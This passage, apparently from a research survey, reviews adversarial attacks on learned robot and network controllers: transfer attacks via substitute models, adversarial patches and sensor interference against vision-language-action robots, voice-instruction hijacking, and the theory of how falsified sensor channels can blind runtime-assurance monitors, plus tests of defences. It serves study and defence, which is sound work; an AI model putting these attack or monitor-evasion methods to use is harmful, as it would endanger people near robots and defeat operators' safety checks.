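The same study lets us separate the quality of the substitute policy from the rest of the attack. The table uses a budget of 0.10, and its last two columns differ in whose gradients the attacker uses. Results in the substitute column are averaged over 50 episodes, and those in the other two columns over 20.

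| Task | Random noise | Substitute's gradients | Victim's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

On CarCircle, an attack computed on a substitute model did 4% less damage than one computed with the victim's parameters. On DroneRun, it did 75% less, and random noise did twice as much harm as the substitute attack. An operator could not have predicted from the setup that keeping the parameters secret would protect the DroneRun controller well but hardly help the CarCircle one.

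#### Reward can hide the danger

On MetaDrive, the attacks lowered the task reward from 256.5 to between 246.7 and 255.8 and raised the average number of speeding steps from 0.01 to as many as 11.9. An operator who monitored only the reward would have seen a drop of at most 4%.

On DroneRun, the reward under attack rose from 829 at the smallest budget to 964 at the largest, while violations rose from 9 to 256. Both rewards are below the 1,137 that the drone earned without an attack, so an operator might notice that something was wrong. But an operator judging by reward alone would think the attack with the largest budget was the mildest.

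### The attack on a physical robot

Fan and colleagues repeated the attack on a small wheeled robot that drove around an indoor track in segments of 300 steps. Its policy was trained on the robot itself. A separate network compressed each camera image into 128 numbers, and the policy received these along with the forward speed and the rate of turn. The attacker changed each of these 130 inputs by up to 0.1.

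The cost in the table is the share of steps on which the robot drove or turned too fast, plus any steps it didn't drive because it had left the track. Two of the attacks aim only to change the command as much as possible, with the change measured by its size in one and by the policy's action probabilities in the other.

| Attack | Gradients from | Off-track exits | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
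| None | – | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | – | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Largest change in command | substitute | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Largest change in action probabilities | substitute | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Inferred constraint | substitute | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Highest predicted cost | victim's cost estimate | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Largest change in command | victim | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Inferred constraint | victim | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

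Five segments are weak evidence that random errors are harmless, but random errors with twice the budget also caused no exits in nine segments. The robot fails because of how the attacker chooses the errors, much as the walking robots did in simulation.

Without access to the victim's parameters, the command attack's effect fell from 83.9% to 34.7%, a clear difference even with only 5 and 10 segments. The constraint attack's effect fell from 81.9% to 65.2% (5 and 19 segments), but a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time if access made no difference (p = 0.24). It is therefore unclear whether the constraint attack loses a little or a lot without the parameters. It still outperformed the other attacks that use the same substitute, with a larger effect in all four comparisons made within a single session.

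A likely reason is that the constraint attack is designed to cause a physical outcome, such as excessive speed, which depends mostly on the task. The size of a change in command depends more on the details of one network, which the substitute may not reproduce. More information did not guarantee a stronger attack either. The attacker with the victim's cost estimate did worse than all three attackers with a substitute, because that estimate hardly varied within the budget and following its gradient mostly slowed the robot.

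The attack took place inside the perception software, after the camera and the compression network. Fan and colleagues describe the threat as a compromised perception pipeline and did not try to deceive the camera. Some of the altered codes may not correspond to any image a camera could produce. In the experiment, one workstation ran both the policy and the attack. A real intruder with that kind of access might well be able to copy the policy's parameters too, and would then not need a substitute model.

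### Steering a robot without seeing its commands

An attacker may want to make a robot do something specific, such as open a window it should close. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) trains such an attacker from 20 demonstrations of the desired behaviour. One network chooses the false sensor readings, and a second learns to distinguish the victim's behaviour from the demonstrations. The first network is rewarded when the second classifies the victim's behaviour as a demonstration. Four demonstrations worked almost as well as 20.

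In the version that the paper calls "no-box", the attacker sees the states but not the victim's commands. Fan and colleagues still classify the method as one that needs queries, because the victim runs throughout the attacker's training and responds to false readings that the attacker chose. The method uses no substitute, since the attacker practises on the victim itself.

The tests use a simulated robot arm trained to do the opposite of what the attacker wants. The attacker could change each sensor reading by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The figures are average rewards for the attacker's task, and the last column gives the reward of a policy trained for that task.

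| Attacker's task | Random noise | Victim's gradients, one step at a time | States and commands | States only | Policy trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 1,069 | 2,891 | 4,760 | 4,626 | 4,868 |
| Close window | 947 | 1,666 | 3,962 | 4,036 | 4,543 |
| Unlock door | 391 | 531 | 3,336 | 3,123 | 4,690 |
| Lock door | 589 | 640 | 2,043 | 1,906 | 3,845 |
| Open window | 322 | 515 | 566 | 557 | 4,508 |

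Hiding the commands made little difference. The simulated arm moves predictably, so an attacker can largely infer each command from the states before and after it. The attacker with the victim's parameters did worse because it considered only one step at a time.

The results varied widely across the ten tasks tested. In four of them, the states-only attack earned roughly 90% or more of the reward that a purpose-trained policy earns, but it almost never got the arm to open the window. Yamabe and colleagues say such failures occur when the victim's normal behaviour is too far from what the attacker wants. They also found the method less effective when the victim policy takes images as input.

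### Large robot models with public weights

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) produce robot commands from camera images and a written or spoken instruction. They usually have a visual encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers, a language model that combines these with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the command. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), recent VLAs use openly published language models, and developers usually leave the visual encoder unchanged or adjust it only slightly. *TRAP* (2026) notes that training a VLA from scratch is expensive, so developers commonly download a public one and fine-tune it on data from their own robot.

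The parameters of a privately fine-tuned robot are then

    θ_victim = θ_public + Δ

and only the change Δ is secret. If the developer left the visual encoder alone, Δ is zero there, and the attacker has an exact copy of the part of the network that receives the image. The attacker does not need to train a substitute, because the public model already is one.

Most attacks on VLAs use a patch, a small coloured square that typically covers about 5% of the image. The attacker may give it any colours, so the limit is on its area rather than on how much each pixel changes. One patch is meant to work for every image and instruction, so the attacker needs no live readings once the patch is ready.

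#### How far the patches transfer

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, introduced patches computed with the victim's parameters, for example to push the command as far as possible from the correct one. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) presents patches meant to work on other models too. It trains a patch to simultaneously draw the substitute model's attention, break the match between image and instruction, and disturb the command.

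In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) tested these and other patches on OpenVLA, a public model with seven billion parameters. They computed seven kinds of patch on one group of tasks in the LIBERO simulator and applied them to three other groups. OpenVLA's success rate fell to 10% or less in every case, and usually to zero.

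Attacks are harder to transfer to other model families. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) computed patches on one OpenVLA model and tested them on 11 others: three OpenVLA models trained for different tasks, four models from the UniVLA family and four from the CronusVLA family. The table gives the average failure rate for each family.

| Patch | Other OpenVLA models | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
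|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 5% | 8% |
| Random noise | 34% | 7% | 10% |
| Best earlier attack | 96% | 18% | 13% |
| *VLA-Hijack* | 100% | 74% | 21% |

The paper reports an average failure rate of 62% across all 11 models. Three models related to OpenVLA nearly always failed, and without them the average is 47%. UniVLA's failure rate ranged from 25% on one group of tasks to 100% on another.

UniVLA may not be a fully independent test. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA and UniVLA both derive from the same public vision-language model, Prismatic-7B. Some of the transfer could come from this shared origin rather than from a weakness common to different designs.

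A VLA has to find the robot's arm in the image before it can move it towards an object. Patches trained only to disturb the command often end up looking like parts of a robot arm, which suggests that they work by confusing the model about where the arm is. Fu and colleagues designed a patch to do this deliberately. It suppresses the features of the real arm and imitates them elsewhere, so the model plans its movement from the wrong starting point, much as a drone would with a false position reading. Even an ordinary picture of an arm raised the failure rate of one OpenVLA model from 16% to 66%, although it had little effect on the other two model families.

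Wang, Xu and Li found the same false arm in the visual features of an OpenVLA model under an older attack. Other patches disrupted features across the whole image. Both types of patch spoiled the model's estimate of its own arm's position. Every task requires that estimate, which would explain why a patch computed for one task also works on others.

Attacks that force a chosen action seem to transfer less well than attacks that only cause failure. *TRAP* uses a patch to corrupt the written reasoning that some VLAs produce before they act, so that the robot does what the attacker wants. Its success rate fell from 48% to 18% when the patch was transferred between two versions of MolmoAct, and from 33% to 9% between two versions of InstructVLA. The MolmoAct test transferred the patch from a fine-tuned model to the pretrained one, whereas a real attacker would usually have to do the reverse.

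#### Attacking through an ancestor

Pang and colleagues gave the attacker even less. Their attacker has no VLA, only the public vision-language model from which the developer built the victim, along with public images and instructions. One part of the attack scrambles the visual features that the language model receives. Another finds traces of the instruction's key words, such as an object's name, inside the language model and suppresses them. Pang and colleagues expect this to work because robot data sets are far smaller and narrower than the data used to train the public model, so fine-tuning leaves much of its behaviour in place.

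Patches computed on the ancestor substantially reduced the success of the VLAs derived from it. The effect was strongest when the robot had to locate something precisely. The effect nearly vanished when fine-tuning had greatly changed the shared visual features, or when the model produced its commands by repeated refinement, which can smooth out a disturbance.

These experiments need careful controls, because even a meaningless patch can make a robot fail. In Pang and colleagues' tests, a plain grey patch at a random place in the image cut OpenVLA's average success rate from 69% to 48%. A patch of random noise cut UniVLA's from 93% to 68%, perhaps because it sometimes covered the object the robot needed. In *VLA-Hijack*, however, random noise raised UniVLA's failure rate by only two percentage points, so blocked vision cannot explain the 74% failure rate there.

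### Patches in the scene and false camera signals

A printed patch on a table is not a measurement attack. The camera reports correctly that there is a patch on the table, and the attacker has changed the scene. In the notation used for the control loop, the two cases are

    patch in the scene:     o_t = h(s_t, with the patch)
    falsified signal:       o_t = h(s_t) + δ_t

Authentication does not stop a printed patch, because the camera's image is genuine. The attacker can place the patch in the room without access to the robot, but it has to keep working as the robot moves and as the light, distance and viewing angle change.

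Fu and colleagues and Pang and colleagues both motivate their work with patches in the camera's view, but in simulation they replace pixels in the finished image, which is mathematically a falsified signal. Pang and colleagues add random rotations, distortions and changes of brightness to imitate a physical patch. The 5% limit on area is reasonable for a printed patch but has no obvious justification for an intruder who can rewrite the image, because that intruder could also change the rest of it.

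The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), divides attacks differently, separating content that the robot reads correctly, such as a sign with a malicious instruction, from corrupted observations. Half of its 58 attacks fall into the second category, but because that category includes both physical patches and interference with the sensor itself, the count does not show how many falsify a sensor's signal.

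#### Phantom Menace

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied interference with the sensors themselves. Their attacker knows nothing about the model's architecture, parameters or training data and computes no gradients. Six attacks spoil the camera image, for example by overexposing, blurring or cutting it, and two affect the microphone through which the robot receives instructions. The researchers tested four VLAs in simulation and then on a real robot arm, with ten trials for each combination of model and attack.

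The table combines the six camera attacks. The simulation figures are averages over four groups of tasks, with the attacks at their strongest setting.

| Model | Simulation, no attack | Simulation, camera attacks | Real arm, no attack | Real arm, camera attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77% | 16% | 5 of 10 | 0 of 60 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 72% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 60 |
| π0 | 94% | 75% | 10 of 10 | 11 of 60 |
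| π0-fast | 86% | 75% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 60 |

The simulation seriously underestimated the danger to three of the four models. π0-fast, for example, succeeded in about three-quarters of simulated runs but in none of the 60 real ones. Lu and colleagues describe the simulated and physical results as strongly aligned, which is fair only for OpenVLA. The real robots may have been more fragile because they learned from only an hour of demonstrations of a single task, and the real interference may also have been stronger than the simulated version.

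When a microphone attack drowned out the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98% of tasks in a group where each scene had only one sensible task, but only 10% in a group where the same scene could call for several. An attack that added a spoken order not to move stopped OpenVLA-OFT almost completely, while π0 and π0-fast mostly carried on with the original task. Lu and colleagues link this difference to how closely each model follows instructions, so a robot that follows them more closely may be easier to hijack by voice.

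#### How much is skill and how much is fragility

The sensor attacks in *Phantom Menace* succeeded on the real arm without any model of the victim, so an attacker who only wants the robot to fail may not need a substitute. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) argue that many current VLAs generalise so poorly that almost any attack might work. They added a spotlight to a simulated scene, which again changes the scene and not the camera's signal. Randomly chosen light cut the success rate of the model SmolVLA from 81% to 15% on one group of tasks and from 89% to 8% on another. Searching for the most harmful light reduced both rates to zero.

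Random light thus caused most of the damage. The search still made the failures worse, and the arm's average distance from its normal path rose from 12 to 22 centimetres on the first group of tasks. But the search required many trial runs of the model, even though the paper describes its attacker as strictly black-box.

Transfer is hard to test on fragile victim models. If a model also fails under random light or behind a grey square, its failure under a computed patch is weak evidence that the substitute helped the attacker. The clearest evidence comes from comparisons in which the same amount of random interference has almost no effect, as with the wheeled robot on its track and the UniVLA models in *VLA-Hijack*.

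### What remains secret

The parameters of a robot built on a public model are only partly secret, contrary to the usual assumption, because the attacker has the starting weights and lacks only the changes made in fine-tuning. Papers on VLAs generally call this attacker black-box, although Liu and colleagues classify even an attacker who knows only the architecture as gray-box.

The secret part still offers some protection. Patches transferred poorly to CronusVLA, and patches from the ancestor model had almost no effect on some heavily adapted policies. A developer could therefore make transfer harder by changing the visual encoder more during fine-tuning, but this might also make the robot worse at its job. Developers keep the encoder fixed because, as Li and colleagues explain, doing so preserves what the model learned from its vast original data set and leaves fewer parameters to train.

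When companies build their controllers on the same public base model, a patch computed on that model may work on robots from many of them, including companies the attacker has never heard of. This may be true even if each company keeps its own weights secret. By contrast, stealing the parameters of a custom-built controller exposes only that controller.

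## Radio networks: a limit on how many channels are false

An attacker with a copy or an imitation of a policy can use it to choose the most harmful small errors. Knowledge of the policy is irrelevant in a different threat model, which lets the attacker write any value, however large, on up to q sensor channels while the others remain correct. A channel is one stream of readings, and the attacker may have taken over either the sensor or the link that carries its messages. The defender has to work out the true state of the plant without knowing which channels are false.

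### From majority votes to observability

Suppose three thermometers measure the same tank and at most one is false. If they report 20, 20 and 90 degrees, the true temperature must be 20, because any other answer would require two false thermometers. Making the false reading more extreme would not help the attacker. If only two thermometers report 20 and 90, one must be false, but the defender cannot tell which. With identical sensors, the defender needs 2q + 1 of them to correct q false ones.

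Most plants have sensors that measure different things, so a simple vote is impossible. However, the laws of motion connect the readings. A plant is observable from a set of sensors if their readings over time, together with the commands, are enough to work out its full state. Take a cart on a straight track, with one reading per second:

    next position = position + speed
    next speed = speed + command

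A position sensor alone makes the cart observable, because successive readings also give its speed. If the sensor reads 10 metres and then 13 metres one second later, the cart was moving at 3 metres per second. A speed sensor alone can't show where the cart is, because a cart at 10 metres and a cart at 50 metres can produce the same speed readings forever.

In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012), Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi proved that, for a linear plant without noise, a defender can recover the state despite any q false channels if and only if every difference between two states eventually shows up on more than 2q sensors. In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013), Shoukry and Tabuada gave an equivalent condition that is easier to use: the plant must stay observable after any 2q sensors are removed.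 They call this sparse observability.

The factor of two comes from comparing two possible explanations of the same readings. Under each explanation, at most q channels are false, so at most 2q channels are false under one or the other. Both explanations must fit all the remaining channels. If those channels determine the state, both explanations must give the same state.

With two position sensors and three speed sensors, the cart cannot tolerate even one false channel, because removing both position sensors makes it unobservable. If the position sensors report 10 and 50 metres, the speed sensors cannot show which reading is false. A third position sensor would raise the number of false channels it can tolerate to one.

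No plant can tolerate false readings from half its sensors or more. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost every linear system can tolerate false readings from any number of sensors below half, but "almost every" refers to systems with randomly chosen parameters. The structure of a real plant can lower the limit. In their simulated power grid, only one of 35 sensors measured a generator's rotor angle, and the grid was unobservable without it, so the grid could not tolerate any false channels. They therefore protected that sensor and falsified others at random. Their method recovered the state in every run with up to 4 false sensors and in over 90% of runs with up to 12. This is a mild test because a real attacker would look for the sensors whose errors are hardest to correct.

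The number of false channels that can be tolerated depends on the plant and its sensors, not on the rule that turns readings into commands. The defender needs to know the commands the controller sent, but not how it computed them. The result therefore applies to a learned policy even if the attacker knows all its parameters.

### A learned policy with a fallback

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) applies this theory to mobile networks. A learned policy could balance the load among cells, the areas that a network's antennas serve, or save energy when demand is low. It might issue commands as often as every 10 milliseconds, too fast for a person to check. One proposed safeguard, runtime assurance, adds a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified and a monitor that hands control to it when the network approaches a safety limit. Engineers then do not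 have to verify the policy, but the monitor needs trustworthy readings.

Some of those readings are load estimates based on reports from phones, so anyone with phones in a cell can influence them. Others come from counters inside the base station that track quantities such as the radio capacity in use. Phones can change these counters by generating real traffic but cannot forge them.

The main example has six cells in a ring. The state consists of each cell's load relative to its target, on a scale where 1 means overload. When a cell sheds load, that load moves to its neighbours. There are eight channels, six from handsets and two from base-station counters. The network stays observable after any three channels are removed, but not after some sets of four are removed, so it tolerates one false channel.

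### What the fallback needs to know

The monitor only has to determine whether the network is close to its safety limit, which doesn't require all six loads. Two possible states that are equally far from the limit lead to the same decision, so the monitor doesn't have to distinguish between them.

Suppose a speed limit is the only safety rule for the cart with two position sensors and three speed sensors. Any one of the five sensors is enough to find the speed, since it can also be calculated from successive positions. The monitor can therefore still find the speed without any four of the sensors, so it tolerates two false channels. If it must also find the position, it tolerates no false channels.

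Al-Eryani proved that the safety guarantee depends on a weaker requirement. When any 2q channels are removed, the remaining channels must still determine the quantity that the safety limit applies to. The table shows the effect on the six-cell network.

| What the safety limit covers | Channels that can be removed | False channels tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| All six cells | any 3 | 1 |
| Three neighbouring or three alternating cells | any 3 | 1 |
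| One cell, or two on opposite sides | any 5 | 2 |
| Total load | any 7 | 3 |

In this model, any single true channel eventually reveals the total load, so a limit on total load tolerates the most false channels. It also protects the least, because the total can look normal while one cell is overloaded and the next is nearly idle.

The figure of 2 is for what Al-Eryani calls a per-cell outage condition, but it cannot hold for every cell. If the monitor could find each cell's load despite two false channels, it would know all six loads, and the figure in the first row would also be 2. For at least one cell, therefore, the monitor can tolerate only one false channel.

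The gain also depends on the network's layout. Across 32 simulated networks, a limit on total load raised the tolerable number of false channels in 78% of them, and a limit on a single cell's load did so in 56%. Neither limit helped when the cells formed a one-way chain.

### Counters that handsets cannot forge

These numbers are for the case where any channel might be false. If the attacker controls only handsets, the base-station counters are trustworthy, and the network has to stay observable only when handset channels are removed.

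With three counters instead of two, the network has nine channels. It tolerates two false channels if any channel can be false, but all six handset channels can be false if the counters are known to be correct. This is because the three counters determine all the loads by themselves, so the monitor can ignore the handsets. With two counters, the network tolerates only one false channel, even if attacks on the counters are ruled out.

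The position of the counters matters as well as their number. The network tolerated one false channel anywhere when two counters were as far apart as possible, and two when they were in adjacent cells. In opposite cells of a symmetrical ring, the counters give the same readings whether the extra load is on the left or the right. Readings from two adjacent cells distinguish these cases and determine all six loads, so the third counter would be unnecessary. Al-Eryani's search for the cheapest placement also selected two counters. The best positions would differ on another layout.

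This protection does not cover an attacker inside the base station, who could falsify the counters too, or phones that create real traffic and report it truthfully. In a separate simulation of the second case, the fallback kept the network safe with up to 2 extra sessions per period but not with 5. The monitor had correct readings throughout, but with 5 extra sessions the fallback could not shed load fast enough.

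### When too many channels are false

The theorem also shows when reliable monitoring is impossible. If removing some set of 2q channels leaves too little information to determine the safety quantity, an attacker who controls q channels can make a safe and an unsafe course of events produce identical readings. No monitor that relies on those channels can tell the two apart, whatever its model or computing power, so any such monitor must sometimes miss a danger or interrupt safe operation. This result applies to all such monitors, whereas the stealthy attacks on vehicles and drones mostly had to evade particular alarms.

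The theorem assumes a strong attacker who knows the plant model exactly and can influence the learned policy's commands. The policy must also be able to steer the network into states that cannot be detected from the readings, which it could not do with actuators in only one or two of the six cells. Errors in the attacker's plant model tend to expose the attack. In simulation, a 1% error made the attack detectable in 92% of cases, and a 0.5% error in 76%. Keeping the plant's details secret can therefore help the defender even where keeping the policy secret does not.

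A monitor can stay safe by considering every state that fits the readings and calling the fallback as soon as one of them is near the limit. Al-Eryani compared several monitors under an attack on more channels than the network tolerates:

| How the monitor decides | Fallback takes over | Highest load (overload = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one plausible state, chosen by the attacker | never | 52.9 |
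| Fits all readings as if none were false | step 14 | 0.77 |
| Considers every plausible state | step 13 | 0.58 |
| Calls the fallback whenever the readings are ambiguous | step 5 | 0.23 |

The load of 52.9 comes from a linear model in which deviations can grow by 48% per step indefinitely, so it is not a forecast for a real network. The second monitor, which represents current practice, kept the network safe in this test. The large failure occurred with a monitor that identifies the plausible states and then picks the wrong one. Considering every plausible state prevents that failure, but the attacker can still trigger the fallback by steering the network towards the limit.

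*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) works out the complete set of plausible states for linear plants. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) tests the approach on a real drone with two copies of each position and velocity reading. When one copy is false, the drone is in the same situation as the tank with two thermometers. The filter changes the planned command as little as possible while keeping the drone inside a 6-metre square, whichever of its plausible positions is the true one. Three of the four attacks drove the drone out of the square when it had an ordinary safety filter. With the new filter, it returned and continued its route, though more cautiously in one case.

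In the hardware test, both copies came from the same flight computer, so they matched exactly until the researchers altered one in software. Two independent sensors would differ slightly even without an attack. The guarantee also requires a single command that is safe in every plausible state. When no such command existed, the drone received an order to stop moving.

### Noise and a misleading number

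With noisy sensors, even the true channels cannot determine the state exactly. For the monitor that considers every plausible state, Al-Eryani derived the bound

    uncertainty in the safety quantity ≤ 2 × noise / margin

Here, "noise" means the total ℓ2 size of the noise over the period the monitor examines. The margin measures how strongly the readings respond to a change in the safety quantity after the worst 2q channels are removed. If the margin is zero, some change in the safety quantity has no effect on the remaining readings.

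In one example, the policy may run while the load is at most 0.20, and the monitor calls the fallback at 0.30, so the uncertainty must not exceed 0.10. With a margin of 0.913, noise of 0.03 gives an uncertainty of 0.066, which is acceptable. Noise of 0.10 gives 0.22, so the monitor may call the fallback even when the load is well within the permitted range. The network remains safe, but the learned policy may rarely run.

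The number of tolerable false channels depends only on whether the margin is exactly zero. On a symmetrical ring, some changes in load cancel out exactly on certain channels, but a model estimated from data has tiny errors that prevent exact cancellation. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 simulated samples, an error of 0.14% raised the reported number of tolerable channels from 1 to 3, while the margin rose only from 0.0757 to 0.0766.

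Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost every system with eight channels can withstand up to three false ones, the largest whole number below half of eight. The fitted model also gave three, so it produced the limit for a typical random system instead of the limit for this network. The mistake is dangerous because an operator would expect the network to withstand three false channels when it can withstand only one.

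Treating any margin below 0.001 as zero narrowly restored the correct answer, as the largest spurious margin was 0.00088. Al-Eryani recommends stating the cutoff used for every published number. If the allowed uncertainty is 0.10, the bound above shows that a cutoff of 0.001 is high enough only if the noise is below 0.00005, and that noise of 0.03 requires a cutoff of 0.6.

### Counting channels or measuring errors

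A limit on the number of false channels suits an attacker who has taken over a device or a message link. For small errors spread across many sensors, a norm budget is a better fit. If someone shifts all eight readings in the radio network by 0.05, every channel is false and a limit on false channels gives no protection, although the noise bound might cover the errors. If someone changes one reading by 100, the norm budget is useless, but the defender can correct the error. Real sensors have a limited range, as *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) notes, so this attacker is somewhat weaker than the model assumes.

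A limit on the number of false channels needs its own justification. A software flaw that lets an attacker falsify one channel may affect every device of the same type, in which case there is no reason to expect only one or two false channels. The division between handsets and base stations is more convincing because it is based on a difference in access.

That division is still crude, because a handset channel combines reports from many phones, and an attacker who controls a few of them might shift the result without being able to set it freely. Al-Eryani therefore also considers a limit on how far the attacker can move each channel, which brings back a kind of norm budget. One version of the network tolerated changes of about 0.13 on all six handset channels at once, but it is unknown how far a real attacker could move them. A designer can also combine a limit on the number of false channels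 with an alarm, as Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025) do in *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*.

### Changing targets, nonlinear plants and computing time

The theory usually assumes that the same channels stay false throughout. Fawzi and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. But an attacker who already controls many channels could change which ones are false at any moment, and Al-Eryani reports that this can defeat networks that withstand a fixed set.

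Real mobile networks are also nonlinear, since calls arrive one at a time and a full cell turns new ones away. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the 2q rule to one class of nonlinear plants, and *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the type of filter used on the drone to nonlinear plants in general. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) still lists nonlinear plants and a full analysis of noise among the open problems.

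Even in a linear plant, finding the false channels can take too long. The direct method tries every possible set of false channels, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of channels. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) proves that recovering the state is NP-hard in general, so probably no method is fast for every large plant. The paper also identifies plants for which a fast method exists.

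Fawzi and colleagues use a faster approximation that minimises the total size of the suspected errors instead of the number of false channels. On a random system with 20 sensors, it always corrected up to five false channels within 15 steps. The theoretical maximum for almost every such system is nine, given 25 steps.

Al-Eryani found a quick way to calculate how many false channels a network can tolerate. For a network of 500 cells and 503 channels, the calculation took about three minutes and gave 125. An operator can do this before the network goes into service, but the monitor has to estimate the state again in every control cycle, which lasts at most a second. The study's estimation method is too slow for that because it tries every set of suspect channels.

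## Defences tested by attackers who do and do not know them

The guarantees against a limited number of false channels hold even if the attacker knows the whole policy. Most defences for learned controllers have no such guarantee. Their designers attack them, usually in simulation, and report how much reward remains. That figure can depend heavily on whether the attacker knows about the defence.

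### Changing the readings before the policy uses them

Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same defences against attackers with and without that knowledge. Each defence places a transformation T between the sensors and the policy:

    a_t = π( T(o_t + δ_t) )

They tried three main kinds:

- Rounding moves each reading to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid.
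- Vector quantisation replaces the whole list of readings with the closest entry in a codebook of 100,000 to 500,000 typical lists.
- A denoiser is a neural network that learns to turn falsified readings back into true ones.

The gray-box attacker here knows the policy's architecture and all its parameters but doesn't know about T, so it computes false readings as if they went straight into the policy. The white-box attacker also knows T and computes gradients through it.

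The table shows the lowest average reward under any of five standard attacks, which range from random noise to PA-AD. Each pair gives the gray-box result first and the white-box result second. Luu and colleagues tried two similar denoisers, and the figures are for the variational one.

| Task | No defence | Rounding | Vector quantisation | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −962 | 899 / 719 | 4,485 / 4,103 | 1,459 / −150 |
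| Hopper | 1,028 | 1,687 / 1,521 | 2,500 / 2,369 | 1,593 / 1,097 |
| Walker2d | 1,782 | 5,651 / 4,019 | 5,211 / 4,823 | 3,240 / 3,143 |
| Pendulum | 89 | 434 / 223 | 703 / 597 | 499 / 121 |
| Reacher | −32.3 | −27.0 / −27.4 | −19.0 / −16.3 | −16.6 / −19.5 |

On Walker2d, a designer who ran only the gray-box test would choose rounding, but vector quantisation does better in the white-box test. On Hopper and the pendulum, the denoiser helps against an attacker who doesn't know about it but is almost useless against one who does.

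The denoiser fails because it is a neural network. An attacker who knows it can follow gradients through both networks and find readings that the denoiser turns into harmful ones. Rounding can enlarge an error when a reading is near the boundary between two grid points. With a grid spacing of 0.1, a reading of 0.50 stays at 0.5 after any error smaller than 0.05. But an error of only 0.02 can make a reading of 0.54 round to 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the policy receives a change of 0.1, twice the budget of 0.05. An attacker who knows the grid can look for readings near these boundaries. On the Ant, the budget is three times the grid spacing, so the attacker can choose among seven grid points for every reading.

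Vector quantisation withstood the attacks best, but it reduced the reward when there was no attack by 30% on Ant, 13% on Walker2d and 6% on Hopper. Luu and colleagues report that it improved the average reward over an undefended policy by 55% in the gray-box test and 50% in the white-box test. Both averages include the same runs with no attack and with random noise, so they understate the gap between the two tests.

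#### When knowing more makes an attack weaker

Against vector quantisation, the white-box attack did less harm than the gray-box attack in 6 of the 20 combinations of task and attack (leaving out random noise). An attacker who knows about the codebook can ignore it and run the gray-box attack, so extra knowledge never weakens the best available attack. The white-box search must therefore have failed to find the best attack in those 6 cases, and the lower harm can't be credited to the defence.

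Four of the six cases involve the maximal action difference attack. This may be because the command doesn't change as long as a false reading falls under the same codebook entry as the true one, so the gradient gives the search no direction. On Walker2d the policy earned 5,560 under this attack, slightly more than the 5,455 it earned without one.

Luu and colleagues count the lack of gradients as a strength of rounding and quantisation, but it helps only against attackers who depend on gradients. An attacker with the codebook could list the entries within reach of the current reading and try each one on a copy of the policy. PA-AD comes closer to this because its director learns by trial and error, but its actor still uses gradients. The white-box figures for vector quantisation are therefore probably too high.

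### A mistake that image researchers made first

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences for image classifiers that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them worked by making gradients useless, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. In one technique, they sent the image through the defence's actual transformation but used a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences whose designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the defence. Those tests had been too weak, often because the designers reused a standard attack instead of working out how their particular defence might fail.

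Xiong and colleagues defended simulated robots with two recurrent networks, one that flags suspicious sensor readings and one that replaces them with estimates of the true ones. Their adaptive attacker searched for readings that would look normal to the detector and still do harm after the replacement. Compared with attacks that ignored the defence, the adaptive attacks changed the robots' reward by between −28% and +63%, and raised it in 23 of 40 tests. Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to the randomness in their networks and the difficulty of fooling both at once. But in those 23 cases an attacker would use the attack that ignored the defence, so the defence should be judged by the lower of the two rewards.

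### Checking the camera against the joints

A more convincing adaptive test dates from 2026. Wang and colleagues found that transferable patches spoil a robot model's estimate of its own arm's position, and they built a defence on that finding. The defence uses the joint sensors, the arm's dimensions and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, then compares this with the position indicated by the model's visual features.

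To do so, it divides the image into small squares and scores each one by how much more its features resemble the robot than the background. It turns the scores into weights w_k that add up to 1 and calculates

    mismatch = √( Σ_k w_k × d_k² )

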